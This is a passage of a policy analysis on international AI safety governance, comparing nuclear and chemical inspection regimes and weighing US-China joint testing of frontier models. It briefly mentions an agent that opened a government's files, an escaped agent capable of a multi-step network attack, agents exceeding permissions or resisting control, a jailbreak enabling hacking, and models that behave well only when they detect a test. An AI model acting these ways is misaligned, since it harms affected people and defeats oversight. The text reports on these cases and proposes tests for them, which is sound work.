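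Each method has gaps that another could partly fill. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or still needed testing against determined attackers. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and the governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised to offer confidential channels, but a report to one's own government is of little use if that government is cheating.

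### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A body for AI would differ from the IAEA in some important ways, and in one respect it would be more like the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

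| | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Plutonium and uranium | Declared chemicals and plants | Chips; models are files that anyone with access can copy |
| Who accepts inspection | Mainly countries without nuclear weapons | Every member, including the United States and China | The United States and China would matter most, and neither has agreed |
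| What follows a refusal | The agency's board can refer the case to the Security Council | Members can suspend a country's rights and refer the case to the UN | Undecided |

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country might make a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. They can also weigh the plutonium to check whether any is missing. Inspectors could not detect the theft of an AI model's weights this way, because a thief can copy them without removing the original. Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, but they have many ordinary uses, and no fixed number of them makes a model dangerous.

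Consent to inspection is a bigger difference. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The United States and China are among the five recognized nuclear powers, which choose what to open to inspectors. An AI body on this model could inspect countries such as Finland and Kenya thoroughly, but it could inspect the leading developers only by invitation, even though those are the ones it would most need to check.

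The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging, because the United States and China have both accepted international inspections under it. Companies in both countries open chemical plants to inspectors, under rules that protect trade secrets. But the weapons the two governments gave up had limited military value, whereas both now see AI as central to their economic and military strength. The treaty also lets a member demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

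Inspectors cannot force a country to admit them. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA into two suspected nuclear waste sites. The agency reported this to the Security Council, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The refusal did give other governments a useful early warning. But with AI, the Council could do little more than issue a warning against the countries that matter most, because the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves.

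An AI body that could visit only declared data centers could miss activity elsewhere, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected its declared sites, and the agency discovered how large the program was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave inspectors wider rights to look for undeclared activity.

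### Objections to an international institution

Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that Americans' own representatives should make their laws. Limited understanding is a good reason not to fix thresholds in a treaty that takes years to amend, but measuring what models can do would help to improve that understanding. The point about representation is more serious, since nobody elects international inspectors. But the United States would join such a body by treaty only if two thirds of the Senate agreed, so Americans would be represented in the decision. Australians had no such representation in OpenAI's decisions about how to supervise the agent that opened their government's files.

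Good replies may not change American policy. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" and would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. While that remains the policy, an institution could publish standards and test open-weight models, but it could examine closed American models only as far as the companies agreed. Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, China could reasonably object that the body inspected mostly Chinese models.

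China also opposes anything that would hold back its development. The call doesn't require anyone to slow down or pause, so it doesn't directly conflict with that position, though mandatory tests could delay a release. China has itself asked for part of what the call proposes. In a position paper submitted to UN cybersecurity talks in July, it called for a global standard and system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). It also insisted that each country may choose its own path of AI development. On those terms, China could support a common test but still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data center.

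An institution that decides which models are safe could also protect large companies from competitors who can't afford the tests, and whoever controls monitoring devices on chips could abuse them. Baker and colleagues therefore wanted safeguards against abuse and concentration of power. Exempting small training runs would help smaller developers, and inspectors could use devices that report violations of one agreed rule without revealing everything a data center does.

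Some critics think an international body would be a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments should instead enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. The nuclear precedent supports him on timing, because 13 years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the entry into force of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Enforcement could start now and doesn't rule out a treaty later. But European authorities would struggle to enforce a fine against a Chinese developer with no business in Europe, and a prosecution for hacking comes after the damage.

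The proposal may next be discussed at the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that it will use that role to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. Because the United States and China are both members, the G20 is a better place than Paris to raise inspection with them, but agreement would also be much harder to reach there.

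## Whether to test jointly with China: the arguments and what could be shared

Comparing test results requires far less of two governments than admitting each other's inspectors to data centers, but it can still reveal secrets. People who agree that frontier models are dangerous disagree about whether Americans and Chinese should test them together. Scott Bessent has left the question open. In his November speech, he said he expected an exchange of testing practices but warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

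*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. "Joint testing" can mean either. A Chinese institute could coordinate with CAISI by running ExploitBench on its own computers and publishing the score for CAISI to compare. Collaboration would involve engineers from both countries sharing tasks, code and access to a model. Most of the objections to joint testing are much stronger against collaboration.

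### Why include China?

Chinese developers are close behind the frontier and release the weights of many of their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model could therefore be available in a downloadable model within a year. A safety standard that Chinese developers ignored would miss many of these open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn after release.

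The best reply is that American and British institutes already test these models, though usually only after release. Casper and Mindermann want developers to find out what a model could do if someone retrained it for harm before they publish its weights. For a Chinese model, only the developer and testers it trusts can do this before release, and those testers will probably be Chinese.

The second argument is that the effects of accidents and misuse spread across borders. James Cleverly made it when he defended China's invitation to Bletchley Park, and Casper and Mindermann call the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest for the same reason. A skeptic could answer, with some justification, that a shared danger doesn't require shared tests, and that governments might gain more from warning each other about incidents or repairing vulnerable software. But warnings are more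 useful when both sides understand the measurements in them. If Washington told Beijing that an escaped agent could complete the 32-step network attack used to test Kimi K3, the warning would mean much more to an official whose own testers had run the same test.

Rivals have also shared safety technology. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each superpower measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped them agree on how to verify limits on such tests. However, a test of an AI model can reveal more than measuring an explosion, which teaches a visitor little about how to build a bomb.

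### Why keep China out?

The best-known skeptics have concerns that go beyond joint testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", as Lim and Kok reported. Eleven days later he asked the Security Council for common testing standards, so he evidently doesn't think the danger of a Chinese lead rules them out. The House Homeland Security Committee doubts that ordinary evaluations can clear a Chinese model. Bucknall and colleagues, who favor some cooperation, give the most precise account of the technical risks.

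One risk is that a test of a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. A test for biological weapons may contain expert knowledge in its questions. Even a harmless-looking score gives a target to a developer who wants a model that is better at hacking. This is a good reason to keep some material secret, but it doesn't apply to a benchmark that is already public. Canada proposed to the Network disclosing a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive data, and this approach would also work between rivals.

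Shared methods could also speed up a rival's work. Testers measure a model's maximum ability through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings that draw out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a prompt that greatly improved results on many tasks and that some developers later added to their models' standing instructions. A newer technique of this kind, shared during a joint test, could improve a rival's model the same day.

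But American testers may have less to lose from sharing than they fear. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model did better with a prompt from its Chinese developer than without it. Developers spend far longer with their own models than outside testers can, so the United States would gain some useful knowledge. Techniques that work across many models are more sensitive, but the two sides can compare scores without sharing them.

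Each country worries that the other will use test results for commercial advantage. In mid-October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems. An opinion article in the state-run Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, presented the order as part of an effort to hold China back. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that a frank joint test would supply evidence for another ban. On the American side, Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese actors have used trade rules favoring international standards as cover to impose ITU standards that suit them on foreign companies in China, though the researchers consider such misuse the exception. The two governments could agree to publish the complete results on the same day. Officials could still exaggerate them, but others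 could check their claims.

Finally, Chinese testing institutes are not independent of the state, but neither is CAISI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations, though it published again in July.

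The objection about independence is a weak argument against comparing public tests but a strong one against sharing secret tests. If a Chinese institute publishes its settings and logs for an open-weight model, CAISI can rerun the test and will probably discover a false score. But once the institute has a confidential hacking task, China's security services could demand a copy, and the Americans might never find out.

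### Which parts of a test rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of safety research for the risk that cooperation would advance AI abilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or create an opening for sabotage. They judged verification methods and written protocols easier for rivals to work on together than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They did not conclude that rivals should avoid working together on infrastructure and evaluations, since much depends on the specific subject.

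Some parts of a single test resemble a protocol, while others are much more sensitive. The table extends their reasoning to each part, from the safest to the most dangerous.

| Part of a test | Main danger in sharing it | What rivals could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Definitions that favor one side's companies | Agree on terms in public |
| Reporting formats | Very little | Use the same form |
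| Statistical methods | Very little | Publish formulas and code |
| Results | Weak safeguards or working attacks become visible | Exchange scores and settings; withhold dangerous transcripts |
| Test questions | Expert knowledge leaks; developers train models on the questions | Use public questions; keep private sets at home |
| Elicitation methods | The rival's models improve | Describe the effort, not the technique |
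| Model access | Copying, theft or tampering | Begin with open-weight models |

A shared vocabulary could prevent confusion when China and the United States compare test results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends distinguishing a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Chinese and American testers could then see when one side had tested a model with filters and the other without. Neither country would have to disclose anything secret to agree on such terms. The paper also suggests starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and making results more comparable over time.

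Elicitation is harder because, as the Network's pilot showed, a score means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. Testers could report how many hours they spent improving the prompts, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped, without revealing the prompts. Readers could then tell a serious attempt from a token one, but only if they trusted the report.

The Open Skies Treaty used a similar compromise. Members could fly over each other's territory and take photographs, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others would see. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty, which shows that careful technical design doesn't protect an agreement from politics.

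Sharing the software for running tests is less risky than sharing the tests themselves. Bucknall and colleagues think general frameworks such as the British institute's Inspect probably reveal nothing sensitive. Someone could still hide a back door in jointly written code. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder, and each country could run its own copy.

### Which dangers to test for first

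Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants third parties to gain dangerous knowledge in these areas. It considers cyber operations especially sensitive, given American concern about Chinese intrusions into critical infrastructure. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024.

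The American and Chinese governments' interests are closest on weapons of mass destruction, but much of the useful test material is secret, so officials could probably exchange little beyond broad findings and ways of making models refuse dangerous requests. The two governments distrust each other more on cyberattacks, but testers can use public benchmarks. Some cyber material will still stay secret, including the classified benchmark used to decide which American models count as "covered" under the June executive order.

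A better first subject for joint tests is whether agents exceed the permissions people have given them. The Global Times article proposed joint arrangements on this and on incident reporting, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested related technical discussions. A test could give an agent access to one folder and check whether it opens another, which requires no information about how to make a weapon. Chinese testers have published more on agents that resist control than CAISI has in its reports on Chinese models, so the Americans would have something to learn from them.

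The main drawback of publishing a test is that models may learn to recognize it and behave well only while it lasts. Institutes could publish the type of task and keep changing the details, such as the names of the files or the agent's incentive to access them.

### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

Model access is the most sensitive item in the table, and a government can withdraw it quickly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a limited group of users. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

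Anthropic disabled the models for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the government's order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The government was worried about a jailbreak that might let people use Fable 5 for restricted hacking tasks. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), Anthropic said the flaws shown to it were minor, the order was a misunderstanding, and it was working to restore access. It also warned that the same standard could halt every new model release in the industry.

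Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in California. The order would have shut out a Chinese tester anywhere in the world and, on its terms, a British or Singaporean one too, unless the government made an exception. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the interruption had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

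Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a system's safety without access to it. Asia Society points out that officials in Washington can easily hear this as a demand for sensitive American technology. Both concerns are reasonable, because the access needed for a thorough test would also help someone copy the model. Since so many Chinese models are open-weight, American testers seldom have to ask China for anything, which leaves China with little to bargain with.

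An agreement on testing closed models would need protection against a sudden order. For example, the Commerce Department could license named testers in advance to use a particular model for a fixed period. It would then have to decide whether a Chinese institute could ever qualify, which is unlikely for now because Chinese companies have been accused of copying American models. Joint work will therefore have to begin with models anyone can download.

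### What unofficial dialogues have achieved

Scientists from both countries have kept meeting while their governments did little together. In these "track two" meetings, as diplomats call them, the participants are often influential but don't speak for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) says it held four between 2023 and July 2025, in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate based in Canada, signed the second and third. Both attended the Shanghai meeting.

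The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. The signatories wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross them. In Venice that September, they asked for research into ways of verifying safety claims. Applying the red lines also requires tests that show how close a model is to crossing one, and the dialogues have not produced them.

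In April 2025, Singapore brought together a broader group of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, who agreed on research priorities and deliberately left out political questions, according to The Decoder (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the priorities included thresholds for intervening and methods for rigorous testing.

The 2026 edition followed a second meeting in May and has contributors from 13 countries. Yao and three other senior Chinese scientists sat on its steering committee, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The contributors, who took part as individuals, included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI is listed. The experts wanted harder evaluations of hacking ability, studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.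 Casper and Mindermann describe the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

The dialogues have probably had some effect on policy, though it is hard to see. Several of the Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements or helped lead the Singapore work also helped bring CnAISDA together, so ideas from the dialogues can easily reach officials in Beijing. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers some of the same dangers, although it might have done so without the dialogues. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI, cites that framework alongside speeches by senior Chinese officials.

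Contact between testers is a more definite result. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office contributed to the 2026 consensus, as did researchers from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They worked on the same text about evaluations, which the Network has not arranged. But nobody is listed from CAISI, the institution that would matter most to a joint test with China, and Asia Society found that American officials had not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers at international meetings.

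### Observer status, parallel tests or a neutral host

Governments don't have to choose between full membership of the Network for China and no contact at all.

The Network could let a Chinese institution attend some meetings as an observer, without a vote or access to confidential tasks. The observer might point out that a proposed reporting form doesn't suit Chinese models. But the Network already publishes its principles and guidance, so China would learn little from watching, and members might speak less freely. Members would also have to decide which institution to invite. CnAISDA represents China abroad but doesn't test models, while the institutes that do test can't speak for the country. Asia Society thinks that official talks might lead Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller, stronger group of CnAISDA's members. Until that happens, the Network could invite individual researchers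 to technical sessions.

Parallel tests avoid most of these problems. American and Chinese institutes would work like this:

1. They choose one open-weight model from each country, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and check that they have downloaded identical files.
2. They pick a public test and publish the settings and scoring rules before starting.
3. Each institute runs the test on its own computers.
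4. They release their scores, margins of error and as much of their logs as is safe on the same day.
5. They look for the cause of any gap that is too large to be chance.

A gap between the two institutes' scores would be informative even if neither had made a mistake. CAISI gave GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench a standard error of 0.9 points. If a Chinese institute's result were equally precise, a gap of more than about 2.5 points would need an explanation other than chance. The two scores already published for that model are about that far apart. The institutes should therefore expect to spend some time checking settings and software before anyone alleges cheating.

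There is some evidence that parallel testing is feasible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones and use some of the same methods. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how two commercial rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models in 2025. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that the companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models again in 2026. Their failure to agree suggests that parallel tests between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily be easy to arrange, even though such tests reveal little.

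Parallel tests would leave out the strongest American models, which are closed, and would compare only tests that both sides are willing to publish. Even so, they would show whether the two countries can measure the same thing and get the same answer, which nobody has yet established.

A neutral host could help with work that has to be done in person, such as working through an unexplained gap. Singapore is the natural candidate because its institute has led much of the Network's multilingual work and has red-teamed with a Chinese academy. The institute also ran a 2026 red-teaming challenge with participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries and tested AI agents for data leaks with South Korea, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

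Singapore's neutrality is less clear than it was. On November 15 it joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reported that the signatories agreed to help enforce each other's rules against "undue access" to sensitive technology. China's foreign ministry criticized "exclusive groupings" in response. Beijing may now question whether confidential material would be safe in Singapore, although the declaration doesn't name China or forbid joint tests, and Chinese scientists helped lead the Singapore Consensus only months before the signing.

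Singapore couldn't have overcome the June order either, because its own testers are foreign nationals under US law. For tests of open-weight models, though, it doesn't need a US licence to provide a room, computers and referees both sides know.
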